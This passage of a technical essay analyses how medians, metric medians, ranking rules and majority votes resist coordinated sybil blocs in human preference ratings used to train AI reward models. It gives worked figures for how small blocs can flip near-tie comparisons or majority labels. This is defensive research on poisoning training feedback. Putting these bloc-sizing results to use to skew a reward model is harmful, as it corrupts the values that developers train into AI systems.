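| Bloc share $b$ | Honest quantile reached | Shift when a bloc adds reports | Shift when an attacker replaces chosen reports |
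|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.714 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

The last column applies to a stronger attacker. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) define a "full adversary" who inspects the data and replaces some of the honest points. This attacker can raise the median to the $1/2 + b$ quantile of the original honest scores by replacing the lowest scores with high ones. Someone who can edit the rating file can do this, but someone who only runs extra accounts cannot.

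Even very close to breakdown the shift is modest for normal data. At $b = 0.49$ it is 2.06 standard deviations, and at 0.499 it is 2.88. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) contains a matching result for finite samples. When $k$ of $n$ reports are bad and $k$ is between a fifth and a half of $n$, the median's error is at most of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\log\frac{en}{n-2k}},$$

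where $\sigma$ is the honest standard deviation. The logarithm grows very slowly as $k$ approaches $n/2$.

The bloc gains nothing from extreme reports, because the median depends only on which side of it a report falls. The 25 sybils in the example could all report a value just above the 63rd honest score and shift the median as much as if they had reported a million. A filter for outliers would not remove these reports. With a mean, the bloc has to choose between reports that look plausible and reports that do a lot of damage.

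When honest reports are normally distributed, no translation-equivariant rule has a smaller maximum bias than the median. Peter Huber proved this in 1964, and Loh's version of the proof resembles the one for breakdown. A bloc that submits 20% of the reports can make two honest populations with centres 0.64 standard deviations apart produce identical data, by supplying the reports that each population lacks relative to the other. Any rule must then give the same answer for both. Its worst-case error is smallest when that answer is halfway between the two centres, and the error is then 0.32 standard deviations, the same as the median's maximum bias.

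For a bad share $\epsilon$ below one fifth, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* bounds the median's squared error at order $\sigma^2(1/n + \epsilon^2)$. The first term is sampling error, which falls as $n$ rises, while the second stays the same if the bloc keeps its share. The two are equal when $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10% for 100 reports and 1% for 10,000. Roughly, then, a bloc with a small share adds less error than chance does in a small group but is the main source of error in a large one.

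Even when nobody cheats, the median of normally distributed ratings is less precise than the mean. Its variance is about 1.57 times as large, so a developer needs about 157 ratings to match the precision of a mean of 100. That loss of precision may be reasonable on a platform with many sybils, but it is harder to justify with five screened contractors.

### Ratings with a top and a bottom

All of the breakdown results assume that a report can be any number, but rating scales are bounded. If scores run from 1 to 7, no set of reports can move the mean by more than 6 points. The supremum in the definition is therefore always finite, so under a literal reading of the definition the mean never breaks down, even if 99% of the reports come from sybils.

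Statisticians have long known about this problem. Davies and Gather point out that anyone who knows the possible range of values in advance can build a rule with a breakdown point of 1. He (2005), in a comment on their paper, shows that this can be done by cutting off any estimate from $n$ reports at $n$ and $-n$. The result can't go to infinity, but it may still be worthless. He advises readers to remember "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition, whose purpose is to find the share of bad data that makes an estimate useless.

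One way to follow that advice is to ask what share of reports a bloc needs to push the result to the end of the scale. The median does worse than the mean on this measure, because a majority bloc completely controls the median while the honest minority still has some effect on the mean. If 100 honest raters all say 4 and 101 sybils say 7, the median is 7 and the mean is 5.5. To lift the mean even to 6.5, the bloc would need five sixths of all reports.

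Smaller blocs are the more likely threat, and against them, how the median compares with the mean depends on how closely honest raters agree. If honest scores are roughly normal around 4 and a bloc making up a fraction $b$ of all raters reports 7, the mean rises by $3b$ points however widely the honest scores spread, while the median's shift is proportional to their standard deviation.

| Bloc share $b$ | Mean moves by | Median moves by, honest SD 0.5 | Median moves by, honest SD 1.5 |
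|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.45 |

The median removes most of the damage from a bloc of coordinated raters when honest raters nearly agree. When honest scores spread over the whole scale, the median removes a fifth to a third of the damage from a bloc of 10% or 20%, and it does worse than the mean against a bloc of 40%.

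Real scores are usually whole numbers, which can make the median even harder to move. Suppose 80 of 100 honest raters say 4, ten say 3 and ten say 5. If 79 sybils then say 7, they supply 44% of the reports and raise the mean from 4 to 5.3, but the median stays at 4.

### When honest raters fall into two camps

Now suppose that 100 honest raters score a joke about a politician, and that 52 of them give it 7 and 48 give it 1. The median is 7 and the mean is 4.12. Five sybils then give it 1. With 53 ones and 52 sevens, the middle score is 1, so the median falls from 7 to 1. The mean falls only to 3.97.

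A bloc of 4.8% has moved the median across the whole scale. This is consistent with the theorem, because honest raters gave both 1s and 7s, so the median stayed within the honest range. The quantile formula gives the same answer. At $b = 0.048$ the median moves to the honest score 52.5% of the way from the top, and only 52% of honest raters gave a 7.

The general reason is that a small bloc has to carry the median past a fraction $b/2$ of the honest reports. If those reports have density $f$ near the median, this takes a distance of about

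$$\frac{b}{2f}.$$

Loh derives the same factor, $1/(2f)$, as the median's *influence function*, the rate at which a small amount of bad data moves an estimate. For normal data, it is 1.25 standard deviations per unit of $b$. In the polarised case, there are no honest reports between 1 and 7, so the density there is zero and nothing limits how far the median can move within that gap.

Hampel's rule of thumb is that such straight-line estimates are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable to somewhat beyond half of it. This seems too optimistic for the median of normal data. At a quarter of the breakdown point ($b = 0.125$), the line gives 0.16 standard deviations and the exact formula gives 0.18, but at half ($b = 0.25$) they give 0.31 and 0.43. The rule does not help when the raters form two camps.

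On a bounded scale, a bloc that submits a share $b$ of the reports can move the mean by at most $b$ times the width of the scale, whatever the honest raters think. For five sybils among 105 reports on a scale from 1 to 7, that limit is 0.29 points. The median has no such guarantee, but it may not move at all when the honest raters closely agree, whereas a bloc can always move the mean somewhat.

A compromise between the mean and the median may have the same problem. In Huber's estimator, each report pulls the result towards it with a force that grows with distance up to a cap. With no cap it is the mean, and as the cap shrinks towards zero it approaches the median. Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that a family of such rules, with limited forces that never weaken with distance, shares the median's breakdown point of 1/2. With a cap of 1.5 points, Huber's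 estimator gives the joke 5.6 before the sybils arrive and 2.5 afterwards, a smaller jump than the median's but far larger than the mean's. The breakdown point doesn't distinguish Huber's estimator from the median, and on a bounded scale it doesn't show that either is vulnerable.

### A majority of honest reports that agree

The median therefore protects a score under two conditions: honest raters must supply more than half of the reports on that response, and their scores must cluster near the middle one. A developer can check the second condition from the ratings, even corrupted ones, given an upper limit on the bloc share. At least half of the honest reports lie at or below the honest median and at least half at or above it. Adding a bloc of share $b$ can't push that median outside the stretch between the quantiles

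$$\frac{1-b}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+b}{2}$$

of all the reports together. If the developer is confident that a bloc supplied at most 10% of them, the honest median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed scores. When both percentiles are 4, no bloc of that size has changed the result. For the joke about the politician, a limit of 5% already gives a range from 1 to 7, and the developer learns that the median is unreliable there.

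The check doesn't test the first condition. If three honest raters give a response 2 and five sybils give it 6, the scores cluster well and the median is 6. The developer can't tell from those eight scores that the larger group is fake, so they need evidence about the accounts themselves.

How closely scores cluster depends on the question as well as the raters. People might well give similar scores for how clearly an answer explains photosynthesis, but a question about abortion could split them into two groups. A vote between two responses has no middle scores, so honest raters who disagree are always at opposite ends of the scale.

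## Medians in many dimensions and in general metric spaces

A rater may rank nine responses, or score one response separately for accuracy, tone and safety. Such reports don't lie on a single scale, so we can't sort them and take the middle one. Their median is usually defined using distance instead.

### A median defined by distance

On a line, the median is also the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For the scores 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, the median is 4. The distances from 4 add up to 4, and the distances from 5 add up to 5. If more than half the reports lie above a point, a small move up shortens more distances than it lengthens, and the same holds for moving down when more than half lie below. The total is therefore lowest where no more than half the reports lie on either side.

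This definition works for any kind of report that comes with a suitable distance $d(x,y)$. The distance must be zero only between identical reports and the same in both directions, and it must satisfy the triangle inequality, $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, which means that a detour is never a short cut. A set with such a distance is a *metric space*, and a *metric median* of the reports $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is any point $m$ that minimises

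$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(m, x_i).$$

Pierre de Fermat posed this problem for three points in a plane in 1629, and Maurice Fréchet extended it to general metric spaces in 1948. Yang (2011), in *Some properties of Fréchet medians in Riemannian manifolds*, recounts this history and proves a bound on how far a minority can move the result. Suppose that every honest report lies within a distance $r$ of some point $c$, and that a bloc supplies a share $b < 1/2$ of all reports. Then every metric median $m$ satisfies

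$$d(m,c) \le \frac{2(1-b)}{1-2b}\,r.$$

The proof compares $m$ with $c$. Let $D$ be the distance between them. An honest report lies within $r$ of $c$, so by the triangle inequality it lies at least $D - r$ from $m$. Choosing $m$ instead of $c$ therefore adds at least $D - 2r$ to the distance from each honest report. The bloc's reports can offset this, but $m$ is closer than $c$ to any one of them by at most $D$, again by the triangle inequality. Since $m$ has the smallest total distance, the saving must cover the cost:

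$$(1-b)(D - 2r) \le bD.$$

Solving for $D$ gives the bound. The bloc affects it only through its share of the reports, whatever those reports contain. A bloc of one fifth can move the median at most $2.7r$ from $c$, a bloc of one third at most $4r$, and a bloc of two fifths at most $6r$.

Honest raters with unusual views would make $r$ large, but the proof still holds if a developer counts them as part of the bloc. If a bloc supplies 10% of the reports and a tenth of the honest raters lie far from the rest, counting those raters with the bloc raises $b$ to 0.19. The median then stays within $2.6r$ of $c$, where $r$ now describes only the other honest raters.

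The bound also holds if the average distance of the honest reports from $c$ replaces $r$, because the proof only adds up those distances. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang, 2025) proves this version with the honest raters' median as $c$ and gives a family of examples that come arbitrarily close to the bound. The joke about the politician belongs to this family. Its honest scores lay 2.88 points from their median on average, so with five sybils the bound is 6.06, and the median moved by 6.

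The breakdown point of a metric median is therefore at least one half in any metric space where breakdown is possible. Nienkötter and colleagues add that $b$ must be the bloc's share of the total weight if raters carry different weights, and that the rule must add up distances, not squared distances. On a line, the point with the smallest sum of squared distances is the mean, and in continuous spaces generally, a single bad report can move such a point arbitrarily far.

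### When the winner must be a submitted report

The point with the smallest total distance may be one that nobody submitted. This is harmless for lists of numbers, but if raters write model answers, the developer may want to choose one of those answers rather than a text halfway between them.

Suppose the developer picks the submitted report with the smallest total distance to the others. The point $c$ may not be among the candidates, so the proof compares the winner with an honest report, which can be as far as $r$ from $c$. The same steps then give a weaker bound of $(3-2b)r/(1-2b)$, which is $4.3r$ for a bloc of one fifth, $7r$ for one third and $11r$ for two fifths.

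A better selection rule is to find, for each submitted report, the smallest ball centered on it that contains more than half of all reports, and then choose the report whose ball is smallest. *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2013) traces this rule to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin and shows that the chosen report lies within $3r$ of $c$ for any bloc below one half. A ball of radius $2r$ around any honest report contains every honest report, so the chosen report's ball has radius at most $2r$. That ball contains more than half of all reports, so it contains at least one honest report. The chosen report is therefore within $2r$ of an honest report, which is within $r$ of $c$.

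For a bloc larger than one quarter, this guarantee is stronger than the one for the metric median, even though the metric median can choose from every point in the space. The rule is also easy to compute, since it needs only the distances between pairs of reports. It is sometimes called the "metric median" too. *Robust and Scalable Bayes via a Median of Subset Posterior Measures* (2014), for example, uses that name for the centre of the smallest ball.

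### Straight-line distance

If the reports are lists of numbers and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, the metric median is the *geometric median*. Here the triangle inequality gives away too much. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved the sharper bound

$$d(m,c) \le \frac{1-b}{\sqrt{1-2b}}\,r.$$

The argument treats each report as pulling the median towards itself with a force of one unit, whatever its distance. At the median the forces balance. Seen from a median at distance $D > r$ from $c$, all the honest reports lie in a narrow cone around the direction of $c$, so each pulls that way with a force of at least $\sqrt{1 - r^2/D^2}$. The bloc can pull the other way with a total force of at most $b$. Balance therefore requires

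$$(1-b)\sqrt{1 - r^2/D^2} \le b,$$

which rearranges to Minsker's bound.

| Bloc share $b$ | Metric median, any distance | Smallest total among submitted reports | Smallest ball | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25$r$ | 3.5$r$ | 3$r$ | 1.01$r$ |
| 0.2 | 2.7$r$ | 4.3$r$ | 3$r$ | 1.03$r$ |
| 1/3 | 4$r$ | 7$r$ | 3$r$ | 1.15$r$ |
| 0.4 | 6$r$ | 11$r$ | 3$r$ | 1.34$r$ |
| 0.45 | 11$r$ | 21$r$ | 3$r$ | 1.74$r$ |

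A bloc of 40% of raters can push the geometric median only slightly outside the ball that contains the honest reports, which is a strong result if the ball is small. An honest rater may still gain by exaggerating.

A developer who aggregates in two rounds gives up some of this protection. Feng, Xu and Mannor (2015), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, split data among many machines, compute a robust estimate on each and combine the estimates by their geometric median. They proved that the whole procedure keeps at least half of the breakdown point of the method used on each machine. If a developer took a median within each of ten labelling vendors and then a median across vendors, the guaranteed breakdown point would fall from one half to one quarter, because a bloc would need only a bare majority of the reports at a bare majority of the vendors. If the developer averaged across vendors instead,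 a bloc could move the result arbitrarily far with a majority at one vendor, which is only 5% of all reports.

### One coordinate at a time

The simplest alternative is the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes an ordinary median in each dimension separately. It too is a metric median, but under *city-block distance*, the sum of the absolute differences across dimensions. Its breakdown point is therefore also one half.

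The coordinate-wise median can still return a result that makes no sense, even without a bloc of coordinated raters. Suppose three raters each divide one unit of importance among accuracy, brevity and warmth, and each gives all of it to a different quality. Their reports are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. In every coordinate two of the three values are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, which gives no importance to any quality. Each report adds up to 1, and so does any weighted average of the reports, but the median adds up to 0.

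The geometric median of the same reports is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Minsker notes that under straight-line distance the median always stays in the *convex hull* of the reports, the set of their weighted averages. So if every report satisfies a constraint such as a fixed total, the geometric median does too. When the coordinates don't constrain one another, as with separate scores for grammar and politeness, there is no such constraint for the coordinate-wise median to break.

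### Why errors grow with the number of dimensions

The value of $r$ tends to grow with the number of dimensions, a problem that the table of bounds doesn't show. Suppose honest reports follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ independent dimensions. The squared distance of a report from the centre is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1, so a typical honest report lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. In 100 dimensions that is 10 standard deviations, so hardly any honest report is close to the centre, even though the scores in each dimension cluster around it.

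A bloc of 10% of raters that reports high values in every dimension moves each coordinate's median by 0.14 standard deviations, the same as on a single scale. By Pythagoras's theorem, these shifts add up to a distance of $0.14 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.4$ standard deviations in 100 dimensions and 14 in 10,000 dimensions.

The geometric median suffers in a similar way. Honest reports surround the centre at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. If the median has moved by $\delta$, each honest report pulls it back with an average force of only about $\delta/\sqrt{\delta^2 + d}$, because most of its pull is sideways and cancels against other reports. The bloc pulls with its full force in one direction. The two balance when

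$$\delta \approx \frac{b\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-2b}}.$$

For a bloc of 10%, this error is 1.1 standard deviations in 100 dimensions and 11 in 10,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that neither rule is adequate in high dimensions because of this same error, which is of order $b\sqrt{d}$.

The *Tukey median* avoids the penalty by considering all directions together. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of reports on one side of any flat cut through it. If honest reports are symmetric about a centre, any cut through the centre leaves half of them on each side, so the centre's depth is at least $(1-b)/2$. A point far from all the honest reports has a depth of at most $b$, because some cut through it leaves all of them on one side. Such a point therefore can't be the Tukey median if $b < (1-b)/2$, or equivalently if $b$ is less than one third.

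If the honest reports are normally distributed and there are enough of them, the same comparison of depths shows that a bloc of 10% can move the Tukey median by at most 0.28 standard deviations in any number of dimensions. The guarantee is far weaker if the honest reports are not distributed symmetrically. In $d$ dimensions, the only guarantee is then that some point has a depth of at least $1/(d+1)$, so the guaranteed breakdown point in 100 dimensions is about 1%.

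| Rule | Breakdown point | Largest shift, $b=0.1$, 100 dimensions | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | 1.4 | One sort per dimension |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | about 1.1 | Fast repeated averaging |
| Tukey median | 1/3 if honest reports are symmetric; otherwise at least $1/(d+1)$ | at most 0.28 | Time exponential in $d$ for the best known methods |

The classic method for computing the geometric median is Weiszfeld's algorithm. It starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with an average of the reports, each weighted by the inverse of its distance from the current guess. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, observe that statisticians have found estimators with better guarantees, but that none has a practical implementation comparable to the best ones for the geometric median. This practicality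 is a large part of the geometric median's appeal. The coordinate-wise median takes even less computation and need not be less accurate. Minsker had earlier compared the two medians when applied to averages of groups of data, and the geometric median had the better guarantee only from 165 dimensions at 90% confidence, and from 15,806 at 99%.

Some efficient methods avoid the dimension penalty. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the fact that if a small share of bad reports shifts the mean a lot, many of them must lie far out in a common direction. Their filter finds the direction in which the reports vary most, removes reports that are extreme in it and repeats until the variation no longer looks unusual. The error then doesn't depend on $d$. But the method assumes that honest reports follow a known type of distribution, and for a general normal distribution it needs on the order of $d^2/b^2$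 reports. With 100 dimensions and a bloc of 10%, that is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Few developers could collect that many full reports on one question.

The penalty may also be smaller in practice than $\sqrt{d}$ suggests. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies machines that train a model together while some send false updates. It measures error against the honest spread, the root-mean-square distance of the honest reports from their mean. For both the geometric and the coordinate-wise median, the error is at most $2(1-b)/(1-2b)$ times this spread, the same factor as in the general metric bound. The number of dimensions affects this bound only through the spread. If honest raters differ in three of 1,000 dimensions and agree exactly in the others, only those three contribute to the spread.

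Allouah and colleagues also proved that no rule can guarantee an error below $\sqrt{b/(1-2b)}$ times the spread. For a bloc of 10%, this limit is 0.35 times the spread, while the guarantee for the two medians is 2.25 times. One reason for the gap is that a median can differ from the honest mean even when nobody cheats. They narrow the gap by replacing each report with the average of its nearest neighbours before taking the median, using as many neighbours as there are honest reports. Like Trim-K, this method needs an upper limit on the number of bad reports, set in advance.

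### Rankings and near-ties

Rankings are the type of report most directly linked to reward modelling, since the InstructGPT raters ranked up to nine responses at a time. The usual distance between two rankings is the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of responses that they put in opposite order. The metric median under this distance is called the *Kemeny median*.

In a small example from Nienkötter and colleagues, four raters rank five responses, and each ranking differs from ABCDE by one swap of neighbours, a different one each time. The median is ABCDE, with a total distance of 4. If a sybil adds the reverse ranking EDCBA, the bound on the median's shift is $2 \times 4/(4-1) = 2.67$, so at most two of the ten pairs can change order. None does, because even the neighbouring pairs keep their order by three votes to two. With three such sybils, who make up 43% of the raters, ACBED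 becomes a median, which reverses two pairs.

Because two rankings of five items can never be more than ten swaps apart, the breakdown point has the same defect here as on a bounded rating scale. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, replace it with a *breakdown function*. For a rule $T$ and honest rankings with distribution $p$, it is

$$\varepsilon^*(\delta) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p), T(q)\big) \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

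The condition on $q$ means an attacker may alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rankings. The function gives the smallest such fraction that changes the result by at least $\delta$, where $\delta = 1$ means a complete reversal.

Its values for the Kemeny median depend heavily on the honest rankings. An attacker has to alter a large share of the rankings when nearly all raters submit the same one, but a small change is enough to reverse the whole result when honest rankings are spread almost evenly over all possible orders. In one of Goibert and colleagues' examples with four items, altering less than 5% of the rankings reverses the order of more than half of the pairs.

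The middle case is probably the most common in practice. Nearly all raters agree on a ranking except for one pair of neighbouring items, which about half of them swap. An attacker can't change much of the ranking but can decide the order of that pair with very few fake raters. Goibert and colleagues compare this to using a few fake reviews to put a product above its close competitors. The Kemeny median is fragile here because it must put one of the two items first even if the honest raters are indifferent.

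Their remedy is to allow ties. Suppose the Kemeny median is ABCD, with 51% of raters placing C above D, 52% placing B above C and 70% placing B above D. Raters are almost evenly split on B versus C and on C versus D, but they clearly prefer B to D, so the three can't all be tied. A procedure that always merges the closest pair first would tie C with D and could never tie B with C alone. Goibert and colleagues' method, *Downward Merge*, sets a limit on how uneven the split between two items can be for them to be merged. Among the pairs within that limit, it ties the most uneven one, along with everything ranked between the two, and then repeats. With a limit of 52%, it ranks A first, ties B with C, and ranks D last.

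In tests with four items, Downward Merge was far more robust than the Kemeny median on rankings with near-ties and on randomly generated ones, and it described the raters' opinions almost as well. It made no difference when raters were nearly unanimous or evenly spread over all orders. But the distance used in these tests is zero when an attack only turns a tie into a strict order, so some of the measured gain may come from not counting that damage. A limit on unevenness also creates a new threshold. If the votes on a pair must be more uneven than 55–45 for the pair to count as ordered, a bloc can turn an honest 56–44 preference into a tie with very few votes, though this does less damage than reversing the preference.

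Computing a Kemeny median is *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast for large numbers of items. Developers could use scores instead. The *Borda* rule orders items by their average rank, and the *Copeland* rule orders them by their majority wins minus losses against other items. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) measured how both rules respond to a bloc. It simulated 3,000 voters ranking seven items on a network with no central server, where voters repeatedly average their data with a neighbour's. Honest rankings were random variations on a true ranking, and each extra swap made a ranking 0.6 times as likely. A bloc of between 1% and 45% of voters submitted the true ranking in reverse. Copeland began to fail with smaller blocs than Borda, but its errors were lower once the false rankings had spread through the network. Both rules withstood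 much larger blocs than the paper's worst-case theory guarantees.

Counting the same votes centrally would show a similar pattern. In this model an honest voter puts two neighbouring items in the right order with probability $1/1.6 = 0.625$, so a bloc that reverses every pair wins the majority votes between neighbours once its share exceeds 20%. Copeland's ranking would change gradually above that share and be fully reversed at 45%. Borda's would stay intact up to a bloc of about 35% and be fully reversed at 37%.

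But some attacks hurt Borda more than the reverse ranking does. To lift the second-best item above the best, a bloc can rank the second-best first and the best last. That puts six places between them, whereas the reverse ranking puts only one. The honest voters' average ranks for the two items differ by 0.53, so a bloc of 8% is enough. Against Copeland the same attack still needs 20%, because a majority vote ignores how far apart a voter places two items. Borda minimises squared distances between lists of ranks, so like the mean it gives extreme reports extra influence. Bounded rank positions limit the damage one voter can do, but they don't limit the advantage of voting this way.

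### The choice of distance

These guarantees all limit how far the median moves under the distance the developer chose. Reports that are close under that distance can be far apart in ways that matter more. For example, if raters submit corrected texts and the distance counts changed words, a bloc could change "take two tablets a day" to "take ten tablets a day" in the median text and stay well within the bound, because only one word differs.

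With the Kendall tau distance, swapping the best two responses counts the same as swapping the worst two. If the developer only uses the top response, a bloc may get everything it wants by changing one pair out of 36. How the distance combines prompts also matters. Suppose two reward functions differ by 10 points on 0.3% of prompts, perhaps those about one medicine, and agree on the rest. They are 0.03 points apart if the distance is the average gap across prompts, but 10 points apart if it is the largest gap on any prompt.

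Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues (2021) apply metric medians to elections, budgets and drafting laws in *Aggregation over Metric Spaces*. They acknowledge that a distance can't express everything voters care about. It misses dependencies between budget items. It also misses the meaning of sentences in a draft law, so a text midway between two coherent drafts may contradict itself. Finally, it implies that two people with the same favourite option agree about every other option.

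The extreme case is a distance that equals 0 for identical reports and 1 for all others. Nienkötter and colleagues point out that a median under this distance never breaks down, since nothing can move it by more than 1. Bulteau and colleagues show that this median is equivalent to plurality voting, in which the most common report wins. Suppose 100 honest raters each write a slightly different model answer, and two sybils submit the same text. The sybils' text has a total distance of 100 from the other reports and every honest answer has 101, so two accounts out of 102 decide the outcome, even though the median formally never breaks down.

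For a single choice between responses A and B there is no real choice of distance, because the only two possible reports are always the same distance apart. Call it 1. Unless the honest raters are unanimous, $r$ is also 1, and a bound of at least $2r$ rules out nothing. The version with average distances is more useful. If a fraction $p$ of honest raters prefer A, their average distance from A is $1-p$, and the median has to be A as long as

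$$\frac{2(1-b)(1-p)}{1-2b} < 1.$$

This simplifies to $b < 1 - 1/(2p)$, exactly the bloc share at which the order of two responses reverses in ordinary reward modelling.

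## Taking the majority when each comparison has few raters

When raters choose between two options, the median is the majority vote. A developer can use it only if several raters judge the same comparison, and even then a coordinated group usually needs fewer than half of the votes to reverse the result.

### The bloc share that reverses a majority

A bloc voting for response B reverses the majority when its share of all raters exceeds $1 - 1/(2p)$, where $p$ is the share of honest raters who prefer response A. The threshold is the same for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, since both methods rank the response with more than half of the votes higher. It is 17% if 60% of honest raters prefer A, 29% if 70% do and 33% if 75% do. It reaches 50%, the median's breakdown point, only if the honest raters are unanimous. When 100 honest raters split 60 to 40, 21 sybils are enough to reverse the result,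 and someone who can edit the stored votes has to flip only 11.

A developer who switches from the vote share to the median gets the same winner and no extra protection against a reversal.

### A reversed comparison at full strength

Taking the majority changes how hard a comparison pushes the reward model in training. If the model still scores A and B equally, raw votes push on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the difference between A's share of the votes and one half. With a majority label, the strength is always one half, as it would be after a unanimous vote. The table covers the case where 70% of honest raters prefer A.

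| Bloc share $b$ | A's share of votes | Push from raw votes | Push from majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.20 towards A | 0.50 towards A |
| 0.20 | 56% | 0.06 towards A | 0.50 towards A |
| 0.28 | 50.4% | 0.004 towards A | 0.50 towards A |
| 0.30 | 49% | 0.01 towards B | 0.50 towards B |

With a bloc of 20%, the majority label keeps A firmly ahead, though it also makes a 70–30 preference look unanimous. With a bloc of 30%, the majority label is much worse than the raw votes, because it teaches the model that B is clearly better, whereas the raw votes would teach it that A and B are about equally good.

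Training on the raw votes also stops changing the gap $d$ on a comparison once the model's prediction matches A's share of the votes. With a majority label, the loss $-\ln\sigma(d)$ keeps falling as $d$ grows, so this comparison alone has no finite best gap, and only the other comparisons and the end of training limit it.

Taking the majority vote is common. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that existing methods train on a 3–2 vote exactly as they do on a 5–0 vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that developers train reward models to predict the majority label and drop or downweight the items on which raters disagree most.

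An alternative to taking the majority is to keep the vote share. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the mean of $m$ raters' votes is an unbiased estimate of the true share, with a variance that falls as $1/m$. But that estimate is poor when $m$ is small. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how many votes it takes to get within ten percentage points of a true share between 30% and 70%. They found that 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 votes and even 75% confidence takes 28 to 34, a workload they call unacceptable.

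### How many raters judge each comparison

Published datasets have far fewer raters per comparison. Most InstructGPT comparisons have a label from only one contractor, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. Lin and colleagues observe that current open datasets usually include each pair of responses once, with a binary label. Their experiments used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons.

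NVIDIA has collected more reports per comparison for its HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert describes as the largest recent human preference datasets released. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five raters scored each response, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required three to five independent raters and again kept three reports. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four reports on every pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

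| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Reports per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts | about 40 | usually 1 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 |
| *HelpSteer2* | 10,681 | about 1,000 | up to 5, of which 3 kept |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept |

Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several reports per comparison, and used only MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Companies publish little about their private data, so their usual number of reports per comparison is unknown, but the cost of extra raters is a problem for them too.

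With one rater per comparison, the median is just that rater's report, so a bloc that supplies 10% of the reports decides 10% of the comparisons.

Three to five raters are enough to take a median, but they often disagree. In about 39% of MultiPref pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Combining their labels still helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every comparison were equally hard and the raters erred independently, agreement would have risen to 81%. The shortfall suggests that raters tend to err on the same comparisons, and those are the ones where a bloc needs the fewest votes.

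### When the platform assigns comparisons at random

If a platform assigns raters at random, the number of seats that a bloc gets on a comparison varies by chance. With three raters, the bloc holds at least two seats with probability

$$3b^2(1-b) + b^3.$$

| Bloc share $b$ | Holds the only seat of 1 | Holds most of 3 seats | Holds most of 5 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
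| 0.3 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Adding raters removes a larger share of outright captures when the bloc is small. With a bloc of 10%, taking the majority of three raters instead of relying on one removes almost three quarters of these captures, and using five removes more than nine tenths. With a bloc of 30%, using five removes less than half.

These figures are complete only if honest raters always agree, because otherwise a bloc can win without most of the seats. Each vote goes to A with probability $s = (1-b)p$, and three raters produce a majority for A with probability $3s^2 - 2s^3$. The next table gives the chance that the label matches the honest majority's opinion when 70% of honest raters share it.

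| Bloc share $b$ | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 69% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 59% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 48% | 48% |

A coordinated bloc of 20% of raters lowers the accuracy of a three-rater majority from 78% to 59%. The majority loses 11 of those 19 points on comparisons with one bloc member, who casts the deciding vote when the two honest raters disagree. It loses the other 8 on comparisons where two or three of the raters belong to the bloc.

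Extra raters help a little when $b$ is below the threshold of 29%. At $b = 0.2$, a developer who pays for five reports per comparison instead of one raises accuracy by five points, but the same money would buy single reports on five times as many comparisons. At $b = 0.3$, which is above the threshold, extra raters slightly increase the bloc's success.

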